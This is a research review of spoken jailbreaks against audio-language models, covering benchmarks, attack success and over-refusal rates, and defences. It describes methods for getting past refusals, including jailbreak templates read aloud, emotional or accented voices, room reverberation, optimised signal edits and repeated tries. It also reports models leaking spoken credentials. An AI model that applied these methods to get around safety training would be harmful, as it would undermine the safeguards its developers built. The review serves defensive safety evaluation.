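# Safety training for speech-native and audio-language models against spoken jailbreaks

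## How a model hears a request, and how its safety is measured

An audio-language model is a language model that takes sound as input without a written transcript in between. Most such models contain a text language model, called the backbone, which developers had usually trained to refuse harmful requests before adding speech. A speech-native model is an audio-language model for spoken conversation, and it usually speaks its answers. A spoken jailbreak is an audio input that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Developers try to prevent this by training the model further, cleaning the incoming sound, altering the model's internal activations, or adding a second model as a filter. How well any of these defenses can work depends partly on how much of the original sound reaches the backbone.

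### Three routes from sound to answer

Suppose someone in a car park asks aloud, "How do I open a locked car without the key?" The question lasts three seconds. The speaker sounds frightened, and a child is crying inside the car. A thief could say the same words, but the voice and the crying suggest a parent who needs help.

In the oldest design, called a cascade, a speech recogniser writes a transcript, a text model answers it, and a text-to-speech system reads the answer aloud. A cascade is easy to build, according to *When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (2025), but errors pass from one stage to the next and every stage adds delay. In the car-park case, the text model receives the ten words, if the recogniser gets them right, but not the fear or the crying. Sometimes the recogniser gets the words wrong. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) describes one that turned "a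 mountie" into "Amante", which removed the only clue that a quiz question was about Canada.

A transcript carries less information than the audio, but it also has advantages for safety. The text model receives the kind of input it learned to refuse in training, and an operator can read that input too. OpenAI's *Voice agents* guide still offers a cascade alongside its single speech model and its full-duplex model (one that listens and speaks at the same time), and suggests the cascade for developers who want to run policy checks on the transcript before the text model responds.

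The second design drops the transcript. An audio encoder turns the sound into a sequence of vectors, and a projector converts these into the backbone's input space, where they sit beside the vectors for any typed text. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, write the steps as

$$H = \mathrm{Enc}(X_{\text{speech}}), \qquad t' = \mathrm{Seq}\big(\mathrm{Adp}(H),\ \mathrm{Adp}(X_{\text{text}})\big)$$

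where Enc is the encoder, Adp the projector (for text, an ordinary embedding table), Seq the backbone, and t′ the next text token, a word or piece of a word. The Qwen team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives concrete sizes. At 16,000 samples per second, the car-park question is 48,000 numbers. The system converts them to a spectrogram with one frame every 10 milliseconds, about 300 frames, and the encoder condenses these into one vector per 160 milliseconds, about 19 in all. A component named the Thinker then writes the answer as text, and a second one, the Talker, produces speech tokens from the Thinker's text and internal representations. The words, the fear and the crying can all reach the Thinker, mixed together in the same 19 vectors.

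A backbone may not use the extra information. Billa compared speech models with cascades that used the same backbone. When sorting news stories by topic, Ultravox agreed with its matching cascade almost perfectly (Cohen's κ of 0.93, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 96% of the time. Words of the transcript also appeared in the models' hidden states, and the models depended on that text information to do the tasks. Qwen2-Audio, however, matched its cascade less closely. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) played models emotionally neutral sentences spoken in emotional voices. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the emotion correctly 34.9% of the time, while always guessing the most common emotion would have scored 16.9%. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier.

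Background sound can still impair a model that makes poor use of it. When Billa mixed in other voices as loud as the speaker, Gemini 2.0 Flash's score for judging whether a sentence was positive or negative fell by 10.2 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for a strong cascade. The cascade's recogniser had filtered out most of the noise before passing text to the text model.

In the third design, the backbone reads and writes sound as discrete tokens. A tokenizer cuts the recording into short frames and replaces each with the number of an entry in a learned codebook. The backbone treats these numbers as additional vocabulary, and a decoder turns the numbers the backbone generates back into a waveform. The three-second car-park question becomes 75 tokens at 25 tokens per second, the rate in *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026).

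How much survives depends on the codebook. Arora and colleagues distinguish phonetic tokens, which follow the sounds of speech and reduce speaker-specific detail, from codec tokens, which come from audio compression and preserve the voice and its acoustic surroundings. Phonetic tokens would carry the ten words but blur the fear and probably lose most of the crying, while codec tokens could carry all three. In *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the loss by feeding the same encoder's output to the same backbone as continuous features and as discrete tokens. Clustering the encoder's vectors into tokens cut the data from about 819,000 bits per second to 650. With tokens, emotion recognition accuracy fell from 65.9% to 36.1%, and the word error rate on noisy recordings rose from 5.4% to 9.1%.

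Tokenization doesn't necessarily remove the speaker's voice, though. *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) cites evidence that speaker identity can be recovered from tokens that researchers had assumed were free of it, and notes that studies disagree about whether rhythm and intonation survive. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* that tokens may discard acoustic cues that matter for safety, while continuous vectors keep those cues but give an attacker more to manipulate. Some systems combine the two designs. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) feeds its backbone continuous vectors and discrete tokens together, each at 25 per second.

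### Refusal and the first words of an answer

A text model fresh from pre-training continues whatever text it is given, and it will often continue a harmful request with an answer. Developers then fine-tune it on harmful requests paired with refusals, and on comparisons in which the refusal is the preferred answer. This training mainly changes the start of the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions. When they made the version without safety training begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%. Pre-training had already taught the model how a refusal continues, so safety training had little to add beyond the opening. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive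 Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that once a refusal has begun, the base model already assigns high probability to the words that follow, so those words produce only small updates to its weights. The updates therefore concentrate on the first few words. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a more general explanation, that early tokens receive stronger updates because every later prediction depends on them.

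*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current models' safety training as shallow in this sense. Other training methods can affect later parts of the answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI's training for GPT-5 rewards the most helpful answer that stays safe, which may be partial, instead of a choice between complying and refusing. If a model's refusal depends on the opening words of its answer, the vectors or tokens from a recording have to trigger those words as reliably as typed text does.

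### Four kinds of spoken jailbreak

The simplest spoken jailbreak is a harmful question read aloud without disguise. If the model answers the spoken question but refuses the same question in writing, its refusal training has failed to carry over to speech. A second kind changes the wording, for instance by placing the request inside fiction. This also works on typed text, and speech is only the means of delivery.

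The other two kinds of attack need sound. In one, the attacker keeps the request but changes the voice, for example by giving it a different accent or emotion. In the other, a program optimises the waveform against a target model until the model stops refusing, sometimes with changes that a human listener barely notices. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar classification, with a separate class for attacks on a model's internal representations. It groups echo, compression and other ordinary processing with the optimised signals. This report groups such processing with changes of voice, because it doesn't have to be computed against a particular model.

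An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients, and can calculate which small change to the waveform makes a refusal less likely. Others can only send recordings and read the answers, so they try many versions and keep whichever works. This is enough for plain, reworded and revoiced requests, but most optimised signals rely on gradients. Keeping the weights secret does not fully protect a model, because developers build on public parts. The encoder in HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni, for example, is derived from Whisper, a public speech recogniser, and Feng and colleagues list an attack that requires access only to the encoder. An attacker who knows the defence can also build an adaptive attack, which is designed to beat that particular defence and may succeed even if the defence stops older attacks.

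### Two rates that belong together

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer after a given attack. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{harmful requests that get a harmful answer}}{\text{all harmful requests tested}}$$

$$\text{over-refusal} = \frac{\text{harmless requests that get a refusal}}{\text{all harmless requests tested}}$$

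A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%, while a model that answers every request has the reverse. Either can look good if a paper reports only one of the two figures. Feng and colleagues tested models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. MOSS-Audio-4B-Instruct had an attack success rate of 5.3%, averaged over five attacks and a condition without attack, but it refused 56 of the harmless requests. Voxtral-Small-24B averaged 54% and refused one. The MOSS model's attack success rate is about a tenth of Voxtral's, but a good part of that difference comes from a general tendency to refuse. It would probably refuse a smaller share of everyday requests, because many of the harmless test requests touch on sensitive subjects such as drugs or fraud.

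The two rates also apply to very different numbers of requests. If a service receives 10,000 requests, ten of them harmful, a model with an attack success rate of 10% and an over-refusal rate of 8% will give one harmful answer and refuse about 800 harmless requests. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what the harmful answer contained, which neither rate measures.

The attack success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Many studies let the attacker try several versions of each request and count a success if any of them works. If each version independently had a 3% chance of working, the attack success rate would be 3% with one attempt and 46% with twenty. Small test sets add uncertainty. For example, five successes in 100 requests are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%. A model that mishears a harmful request and gives an irrelevant reply counts as safe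 even though it did not refuse.

### Who decides, and whose voice

When there are thousands of answers, another language model usually judges whether each one is harmful. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4. Feng and colleagues used an open model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, with separate instructions for the two rates. For attack success, it reads the request and the answer and returns 1 if the answer gives specific, usable help with the harmful part, and 0 if the answer refuses or stays vague. Four graduate students labelled a sample of the same answers to check the judge, and agreement was high, with a κ of 0.858 for harmful answers and 0.813 for refusals.

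That kind of agreement shows that the judge applies its instructions much as people would. Different teams may write different instructions, so attack success rates from two papers are hard to compare even when the models and requests match. Partial answers like those GPT-5's training encourages are even harder to score because a judge with two labels must label them either safe or harmful. A judge that reads text also cannot assess how a spoken answer sounded.

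Researchers mostly make the spoken requests by running written test questions through a text-to-speech system. They already have large collections of harmful requests in writing, and a synthesizer lets them keep the words fixed while they vary the accent or the emotion. Feng and colleagues gave most of their recordings one default voice, a middle-aged man speaking neutral English at normal speed. They also ran samples of their altered recordings through a speech recognizer and regenerated those in which it got too many words wrong, so that garbled speech alone would not explain a success or failure.

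Such recordings lack the hesitations, cheap microphones and room noise of real use, and an artificial accent may differ from a native one. Feng and colleagues therefore treat their results as evidence that a weakness exists, and decline to estimate how often attacks would succeed outside the laboratory. OpenAI advises developers of voice products to start testing with synthetic speech, because it makes comparisons repeatable, then replay recordings of people, and finally test whole conversations with a simulated caller.

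## Do models refuse spoken requests less often than typed ones?

For plain harmful requests, the difference is usually a few percentage points and can go either way. The gap is large in a few models whose refusals did not carry over to speech, and in some older models when the request is wrapped in a jailbreak. It reverses in models that follow speech poorly and in Google's Gemini 3 models, which in most cases refused spoken harmful requests more often than typed ones.

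### Plain requests

*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 246 harmful requests from four text benchmarks and put them to twelve models, first in writing and then in a synthetic American voice. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and a 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. Human reviewers who checked 180 answers nearly always agreed with GPT-4o (κ of 0.97). The whole benchmark has 11,316 written and 245,355 recorded samples, but about 94% of the recordings belong to attacks made for audio. The direct comparison between written and spoken requests uses the 246 pairs.

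The average attack success rate was 17.0% for typed requests and 21.5% for spoken ones.

| Model | Form in which sound reaches the backbone | Typed (%) | Spoken (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | vectors | 9.6 | 58.9 | +49.3 |
| VITA-1.0 | vectors | 12.6 | 41.5 | +28.9 |
| Freeze-Omni | vectors | 9.8 | 13.0 | +3.2 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | not public | 0.8 | 3.3 | +2.5 |
| DiVA | vectors | 5.3 | 7.7 | +2.4 |
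| VITA-1.5 | vectors | 12.6 | 14.6 | +2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | not public | 4.1 | 5.7 | +1.6 |
| GLM-4-Voice | tokens | 18.7 | 19.5 | +0.8 |
| SALMONN | vectors | 38.2 | 38.6 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | vectors | 6.9 | 7.3 | +0.4 |
| SpeechGPT | tokens | 29.8 | 20.7 | −9.1 |
| Spirit LM | tokens | 56.1 | 27.2 | −28.9 |

LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 account for the whole gap. Without them, the average rate of harmful answers is 18.2% for typed requests and 15.8% for spoken ones, so speech looks safer. This reversal comes from SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, and Peng and colleagues attribute it to those two models' poor performance on audio. The remaining eight models all gave harmful answers more often to spoken requests, but by at most 3.2 percentage points. GPT-4o-Audio gave eight harmful answers to spoken requests and two to typed ones.

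The typed condition was not purely text for six of the twelve models, which require some audio and so received a second of silence along with the text. The use of a synthetic voice seems to have mattered little, since the average attack success rate was again 21.5% when six people recorded all 246 requests.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with *VoxSafeBench*, a benchmark of 22 tasks on safety, fairness and privacy in English and Chinese. In one group of tasks, the risk lies in the words, and each item exists as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied voices and background sounds. In the other group, the words are harmless and the risk comes from the speaker or the setting. Wang and colleagues discarded synthetic recordings in which a speech recogniser got more than 5% of the words wrong. The English refusal rates below cover plain harmful requests and single-message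 jailbreaks. "Thinking" marks a variant that reasons before it answers.

| Model | Plain, typed (%) | Plain, clean speech (%) | Jailbreak, typed (%) | Jailbreak, spoken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 | 98.5 | 78.0 | 63.3 |
| Mimo-Audio | 93.3 | 94.3 | 22.5 | 45.6 |
| Mimo-Audio, thinking | 94.4 | 95.3 | 13.5 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 | 98.2 | 43.6 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni, thinking | 98.6 | 98.4 | 29.2 | 30.9 |
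| Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3 | 92.2 | 17.4 | 47.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5 | 92.1 | 24.3 | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | not tested | 97.0 | not tested | 20.2 |

Without a jailbreak, every open model refused more than 91% of harmful requests in both languages and all three conditions. In English, switching from text to clean speech changed their refusal rates by at most one percentage point. GPT-4o-Audio also refused more than 91%, but its results cover only speech, so they can't be compared with text. Gemini-3-Pro's refusal rate rose from 82.5% on English text to 92.1% on clean English speech. In Chinese, its rate rose by only 3 points, and Gemini-3-Flash's fell from 89.1% on text to 84.7% on speech with varied voices.

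A third comparison found that two models were less safe when requests were spoken. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, gave Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio and Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal 1,400 harmful requests, both as text and in one synthetic voice. They scored an answer only if it showed that the model had understood the request. Of the spoken requests that passed this check, 11.4% got a harmful answer from Qwen2-Audio and 9.9% from Phi-4-multimodal. Aloufi and colleagues put the relative loss of safety from text to audio at about 31% for Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Phi-4-multimodal.

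Those two percentages are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the typed rates. If the 31% is a rise in harmful answers, Qwen2-Audio's typed rate was about 8.7% and the gap is under 3 points, close to the 0.4 points in JALMBench. If it is a fall in refusals, the refusal rate was about 67% for typed requests and 46% for spoken ones, a gap of 21 points. The spoken rates are also uncertain, because a human annotator agreed with the automatic judge's safety label on only 68% of 50 answers.

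### Encoders, tokens and training

Peng and colleagues plotted the backbone's last-layer activations for harmless, harmful and jailbreak requests to see why some models stop refusing when requests are spoken. In LLaMA-Omni, the typed requests formed separate groups, while the spoken ones fell into a single cluster regardless of intent. Qwen2-Audio also feeds its backbone continuous vectors, as LLaMA-Omni does, but its spoken requests formed separate groups. In GLM-4-Voice, which turns each 80 milliseconds of speech into a token, typed and spoken requests overlapped. Peng and colleagues conclude that text safety carries over to speech best when a model receives discrete tokens and trains on interleaved speech and text.

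The paper's own results only weakly support this conclusion. The 19.5% for GLM-4-Voice comes from one table, but other tables in the paper give 26.4% for the same spoken requests. Using 26.4%, the model's gap would be 7.7 points, larger than for any vector-based model except LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0. The other two token-based models were safer with spoken requests, but probably because they understood less of what was said.

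The vector-based models also differ too much for the input format to be the main cause. LLaMA-Omni, Qwen2-Audio and DiVA all use the same Whisper encoder. LLaMA-Omni and DiVA also have closely related backbones, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3, yet one gave harmful answers to 58.9% of spoken requests and the other to 7.7%. The gap shrank from 28.9 points in VITA-1.0 to 2.0 in VITA-1.5, although the developers also changed the backbone. How developers train the model to connect speech with text probably matters more than whether the backbone gets vectors or tokens.

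### Jailbreaks written for text

If a model represents a spoken sentence and its written version in nearly the same way, its refusals should carry over to speech, and so should the known ways around them. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, express this as a bound. Suppose the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, is at most δ between the internal representations of spoken and typed jailbreaks. Then

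$$\left|\Pr_{\text{audio}}(\text{harmful answer}) - \Pr_{\text{text}}(\text{harmful answer})\right| \le \sqrt{\delta/2}$$

With δ = 0.02, the two probabilities can differ by at most 0.1, so a jailbreak that works 60% of the time when typed must work at least 50% of the time when spoken. At δ = 2, the bound is 1, which any two probabilities satisfy. The same reasoning applies to refusals. If the divergence on plain requests is small, a model that refuses them when typed will mostly refuse them when spoken.

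Chen and colleagues had a synthetic voice read text jailbreaks aloud to recent models. These spoken jailbreaks worked about as well as attacks designed for audio, and often better. They still worked when the attacker could reach the target model only through audio. A developer who tests a voice model only against manipulated sound will therefore miss a large, mature set of attacks that require only a text-to-speech system.

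Of the four text jailbreaks in JALMBench, two succeeded more often in speech than in writing, and two succeeded less often. Putting examples of harmful answers before the request had an average success rate of 15.6% in writing and 42.3% in speech. Persuasive rewording, which counted as a success if any of 40 versions worked, rose from 86.3% to 90.4%. The success rate fell from 36.8% to 21.8% for nested fictional scenes and from 33.2% to 22.8% for a stock jailbreak template.

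The template's average combines opposite results. On SALMONN, it worked for 83.3% of typed requests but only 8.5% of spoken ones. Spoken requests without the template succeeded 38.6% of the time, so SALMONN probably failed to follow the requests in the long recordings. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same template worked for 12.2% of typed requests and 72.4% of spoken ones. Gemini evidently understood the recordings, but its refusals of the typed requests did not carry over to speech.

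The newer models in VoxSafeBench mostly refused spoken requests more often than typed ones. Jailbreaks cut refusals sharply in both speech and text, but in English every model tested in both except Kimi-Audio refused at least slightly more of the single-message jailbreaks when they were spoken. Gemini-3-Flash refused 17.4% of the typed ones and 47.7% of the spoken ones. Attacks spread over several turns lowered refusals further, with Gemini-3-Flash refusing 12.5% in text and 24.2% in speech.

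Gemini-3-Flash often answered jailbreaks that it could identify as unsafe. It refused only 17.4% of the typed English prompts, but flagged 78.4% of them when Wang and colleagues asked it whether they were unsafe. It refused far more of the spoken versions but flagged slightly fewer, 71.6%, so better detection can't explain the extra refusals.

### Moderation tools made for other models

Peng and colleagues also tried five general-purpose defences. Three were safety instructions that other researchers had written for models that accept images, with the word "image" changed to "audio". The other two, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, were filters that block the model's answer if it looks harmful. Peng and colleagues gave the filters the answer without the request because they could not reliably transcribe recordings with altered speed, pitch or noise.

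Without any defence, the attack success rate averaged 53.7% across plain spoken requests and eight attacks. Azure's filter lowered it to 43.1% and Llama Guard to 35.7%. The strongest defence, an instruction called AdaShield, lowered it to 34.1%. For attacks that try many versions of a request, Llama Guard more than doubled the average number of attempts before a success, but an attacker who kept trying could still succeed.

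AdaShield also reduced accuracy on 455 spoken multiple-choice questions by up to 6.3%, while the filters had little effect on accuracy. The questions cover common knowledge and would seldom prompt a refusal, so they are a poor test of over-refusal.

### Secrets spoken aloud

VoxSafeBench's results on plain requests are reassuring except on privacy. In one task, the user mentions a credential, such as a card number or an access key, and asks the model to repeat, format, check or save it. Under the benchmark, the correct response is not to restate it. Gemini-3-Pro leaked the credential in 23.9% of typed cases, 77.7% of cases in clean speech and 81.2% with varied voices. Gemini-3-Flash's leak rate rose from 68.5% in text to 89.8% in clean speech. For personal matters such as health or relationships, Gemini-3-Pro's rate rose from 8.0% in text to 37.3% in speech.

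The increase is specific to the Gemini models. The open models leaked credentials in 62% to 75% of cases in clean speech, a high rate but 3 to 7 points lower than in text. Gemini-3-Pro handled harmful requests more safely in speech than in text but leaked secrets more often, and these two results together don't support a general claim that speech weakens safety training. Gemini-3-Flash leaked 88.8% of the credential items in clean English speech even though it identified 98.0% as sensitive. Some of these leaks would be harmless in practice, since a person who dictates their own card number may want to hear it read back.

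### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they tested models of different ages. Peng and colleagues tested systems such as SpeechGPT and LLaMA-Omni, which were early attempts to add speech to a text model. The open models in VoxSafeBench are newer, and Wang and colleagues chose them because they understand audio well. Age isn't the full explanation, though, since Qwen2-Audio is also an early model and shows almost no gap in JALMBench.

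The judges also applied different definitions of refusal. Aloufi and colleagues counted only explicit refusals. Qwen2-Audio explicitly refused 46% of the spoken requests it understood and gave harmless answers, such as general information or discouragement, to another 42%. Wang and colleagues count harmless deflections as refusals. Under a similar rule, the same Qwen2-Audio responses would give a refusal rate of about 88%.

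When a model mishears spoken requests, the results can hide or reverse a safety gap between speech and text. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of typed requests. If it mishears 30% of spoken requests, gives no harmful answers to those, and treats the rest exactly as it treats text, its spoken attack success rate will be 14%, and speech will look safer. JALMBench doesn't correct for this, and its tests in other languages suggest the effect is large. Spirit LM's rate fell from 27.2% in spoken English to 2.0% in Russian, which Peng and colleagues attribute to a lack of non-English training data. Qwen2-Audio's rose from 7.3% to 19.1%, so a model that understands a language may still refuse less in it. Aloufi and colleagues removed misunderstood requests before scoring, which may be one reason they found a loss of safety where JALMBench found almost none for the same model. The filter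 in VoxSafeBench is weaker, because another model can still mishear a recording that one speech recogniser transcribes correctly.

Answer length may also matter. Wang and colleagues think typed jailbreaks did more damage because models give longer and more detailed answers to text, and more often give short refusals to speech. If so, the models elaborate less when answering spoken requests but are no better at judging them. An experiment that held answer length fixed could test this explanation.

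## How tone, accent and background sound change refusals

Some models refuse a harmful request in one tone or accent but answer it in another, when they should refuse it in any voice. Many models also ignore the speaker's voice when it matters to an otherwise harmless request. For example, a question about power drills may need a different answer when a child asks it, but these models respond as if they had only the transcript.

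### Emotion

To isolate the effect of emotion, Feng, Liu and colleagues synthesized 520 harmful requests in a neutral voice and in five emotions at three intensities (*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, 2025). Each request kept the same wording in every version, and the speaker's characteristics stayed the same across all 8,320 recordings. The team remade any recording unless at least three annotators agreed on its emotion and intensity. GPT-4o then judged whether the answers from ten models were harmful.

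| Model | Neutral voice, harmful answers (%) | Lowest rate among the emotions (%) | Highest rate among the emotions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 0.1 (angry) | 0.4 (sad) |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0.4 | 0.4 (angry) | 1.0 (fearful) |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.5 | 1.2 (angry) | 2.8 (sad) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.7 | 2.0 (sad) | 3.1 (disgusted, happy) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.1 | 2.8 (angry) | 4.8 (disgusted) |
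| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 3.3 | 3.1 (sad) | 8.0 (angry) |
| SpeechGPT | 17.5 | 12.8 (angry) | 16.4 (sad) |
| SALMONN 7B | 34.2 | 21.7 (fearful) | 32.2 (happy) |
| Typhoon-audio | 64.0 | 67.5 (fearful) | 71.8 (angry) |
| SALMONN 13B | 72.9 | 70.8 (angry) | 81.0 (disgusted) |

The most dangerous emotion varied by model. Anger produced the lowest rate of harmful answers of the five emotions in six models, but it more than doubled MiniCPM's rate compared with a neutral voice. SpeechGPT and SALMONN 7B gave harmful answers most often when the voice was neutral. In the Qwen and Gemini models, the riskiest emotion added less than two percentage points to the rate.

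The tests by Feng and colleagues suggest that a stronger emotion doesn't reliably make a model less safe. The researchers also conclude that moderate emotion is often riskier than mild or strong emotion. When they tested each model on its riskiest emotion, this held for five of the ten, by margins of 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points, but the largest differences followed other patterns. MiniCPM's rate rose from 3.7% for moderate anger to 16.9% for strong anger, while SALMONN 13B's was 72.3% for moderate disgust and 88.1% for mild disgust. Averaged over the ten models, moderate emotion had the lowest rate, 21.2%, compared with 22.3% for mild and 23.0% for strong, although a few weak models dominate that average.

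The study's results also depend on how failure is measured. When SALMONN 7B was given angry requests, 91.3% of its answers lacked a standard refusal phrase such as "I am sorry", the highest share for any of the six deliveries. But only 22.3% of all its answers to angry requests were harmful, its second-lowest rate. Searching only for refusal phrases would have made anger look like this model's greatest weakness.

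### Age and gender

*StyleBreak* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found larger effects in four open models. Saying the same words with emotion raised the attack success rate by an average of 9.1 points. The rate was 13.3 points higher for elderly voices than for children's voices, and 8.3 points higher for male voices than for female ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the models are better at resisting attacks in high-pitched voices.

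Both studies took their requests from the same text benchmark and used versions of the same speech synthesizer, so other choices probably explain much of the difference. Feng and colleagues kept the speaker fixed. StyleBreak imitated several reference clips for each style, so changing the emotion could also change the speaker and recording quality. It also used a small trained classifier to decide whether an attack had succeeded.

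The full StyleBreak attack rewrites the request in emotional language, varies the voice, and uses a network trained on earlier attempts to choose the style. With three tries per request, the attack success rate against Qwen2-Audio was 10.0% for plain speech and 15.3% for the reworded requests. Randomly chosen voices raised it only to 17.2%, while the trained network raised it to 30.5%. For MERaLiON, another open model, random voices accounted for most of the increase, raising the rate from 20.5% to 35.1%. The final test used 50 requests, so small differences between these figures mean little.

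### Accent and reverberation

Accented English alone had almost no effect on attack success in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2025). The study tested five models with synthetic voices trained on English from Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the Philippines, Kenya and Nigeria. Attacks in these accents succeeded 2.5% of the time on average, compared with 2.0% for an American voice. Language mattered more, with spoken German requests succeeding 12.3% of the time and typed German ones 3.9%.

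A second group of voices, built for other languages but made to read English, averaged 11.4%, ranging from 2.8% for Chinese voices to 19.3% for Japanese ones. These voices are a poor guide to how models treat people from those countries. A synthesizer built for Japanese may pronounce English words in ways that a Japanese speaker of English would not, and the model may then miss the word that would have triggered a refusal. The voices in the first group, which the paper calls "natural" accents, are also synthetic. That group had only one voice per accent, so the study can't separate the effect of an accent from that of a particular voice.

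Roh and colleagues then added the reverberation of an ordinary room. The average rate for the six accented voices rose from 2.5% to about 32%, and MERaLiON's rate for the Kenyan voice rose from 4.0% to 61.3%. But the rate for the American voice also rose, from 2.0% to about 28%, so reverberation accounts for most of the increase.

Much of this speech was also hard to understand. The speech recogniser Whisper, which all five models build on, made 38 errors per 100 words on the reverberant American recordings and 101 on the Kenyan ones. (The rate can exceed 100 because added words count as errors.) Some answers that the automatic judge labelled harmful may therefore respond to a different question from the one in the recording. Roh and colleagues checked the judge against human labels, but they used answers to recordings with a milder echo, in five languages other than English.

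The study also tested a simple defence, a system prompt with three examples of safe answers to unsafe questions. On reverberant German speech, it cut the success rate of attacks on Ultravox from 47.8% to 30.4%, but the rate for MiniCPM rose slightly, from 22.9% to 25.4%.

### Small changes to the signal

*Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small edits to a recording can weaken refusals. Its benchmark, AJailBench, contains 1,495 text jailbreak prompts read aloud by synthetic voices in four English accents. An automated search then combined small changes to volume, timing, pitch and background noise. Human listeners had set limits on each change so the words would keep their meaning.

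| Model | No refusal phrase, original (%) | No refusal phrase, edited (%) | Policy violation, original (%) | Policy violation, edited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 35.6 | 43.3 | 57.7 | 47.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 49.1 | 52.6 | 66.4 | 53.7 |
| DiVA | 58.0 | 67.4 | 58.0 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.1 | 73.7 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4o | 23.5 | 31.4 | 35.0 | 24.9 |

Song and colleagues count an attack as successful when the answer contains no refusal phrase. By that measure, the edits made all five models more vulnerable. The search looked for edits that made answers less like refusals, which is almost exactly what the success rate measures. But the share of answers that violated policy fell in all five models, and the answers became less relevant to the requests. A separate harmfulness score rose in four models, in most cases only slightly. The edits disrupted refusals, but the results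 don't show that they made harmful help much easier to get.

Newer models' refusals are more stable when the request is plain. When Wang and colleagues replaced clean speech in VoxSafeBench with varied accents, ages, emotions and backgrounds, no model's refusal rate for harmful English requests changed by more than 0.7 points. In Chinese, Gemini-3-Flash had the largest change, a fall of 3.4 points. These figures are averages over many voices, so one voice could still be unusually effective at getting past refusals.

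### Repeated tries

An attacker needs only one voice that works. The earlier figures, 3% with one try and 46% with twenty, come from a simple formula. If each of n renderings succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is

$$1-(1-p)^n, \qquad \text{so for } p=0.03,\ n=20:\quad 1-0.97^{20}\approx 0.46$$

The calculation assumes that every request is equally vulnerable and that one failure reveals nothing about the next try. Neither is realistic. An average of 3% per try can conceal very different situations:

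| How vulnerable the requests are | Success with 1 try (%) | Success with 20 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 3% chance on each try | 3 | 46 |
| One request in ten has a 30% chance on each try, the rest have none | 3 | 10 |
| Three requests in 100 always succeed, the rest never do | 3 | 3 |

Similar spoken versions of a request tend to fail together because the encoder turns them into similar vectors. If a model always picks its most probable next token, replaying the same recording produces the same answer. In StyleBreak, repeating the plain spoken request brought no improvement at first, while varying the style raised the attack success rate by 30.5 points within ten tries.

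Dependence between tries can also help the attacker. Li and colleagues found that the most effective style on Qwen2-Audio varied by request. If each of the twenty renderings worked on a different 3% of requests, together they would succeed on 60%, more than the 46% expected from independent tries. An attacker can also use earlier failures to choose renderings with a better than average chance of success.

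In the emotion study, the share of requests that got a harmful answer to at least one recording is very uncertain. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave harmful answers to about 3.4% of all recordings, and each request had 16 recordings. If the outcomes were independent, the share would be about 43%. The study's averages establish only that it is at least 6.2%, the rate for moderate disgust alone.

### When the speaker or setting should change the answer

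In another part of VoxSafeBench, the words are harmless and only the sound gives a reason for caution. A child asks how to use a power drill, or someone with slurred speech asks for directions to drive home. In other items, an adult asks about graphic horror films while a child can be heard nearby, or wants to loop a recording at a school exhibition when a fascist anthem is audible in the background. Before each item, the model received a standard reminder to consider the speaker, the delivery and the background. A response counted as aware only if it named the cue and then warned, refused or redirected the user.

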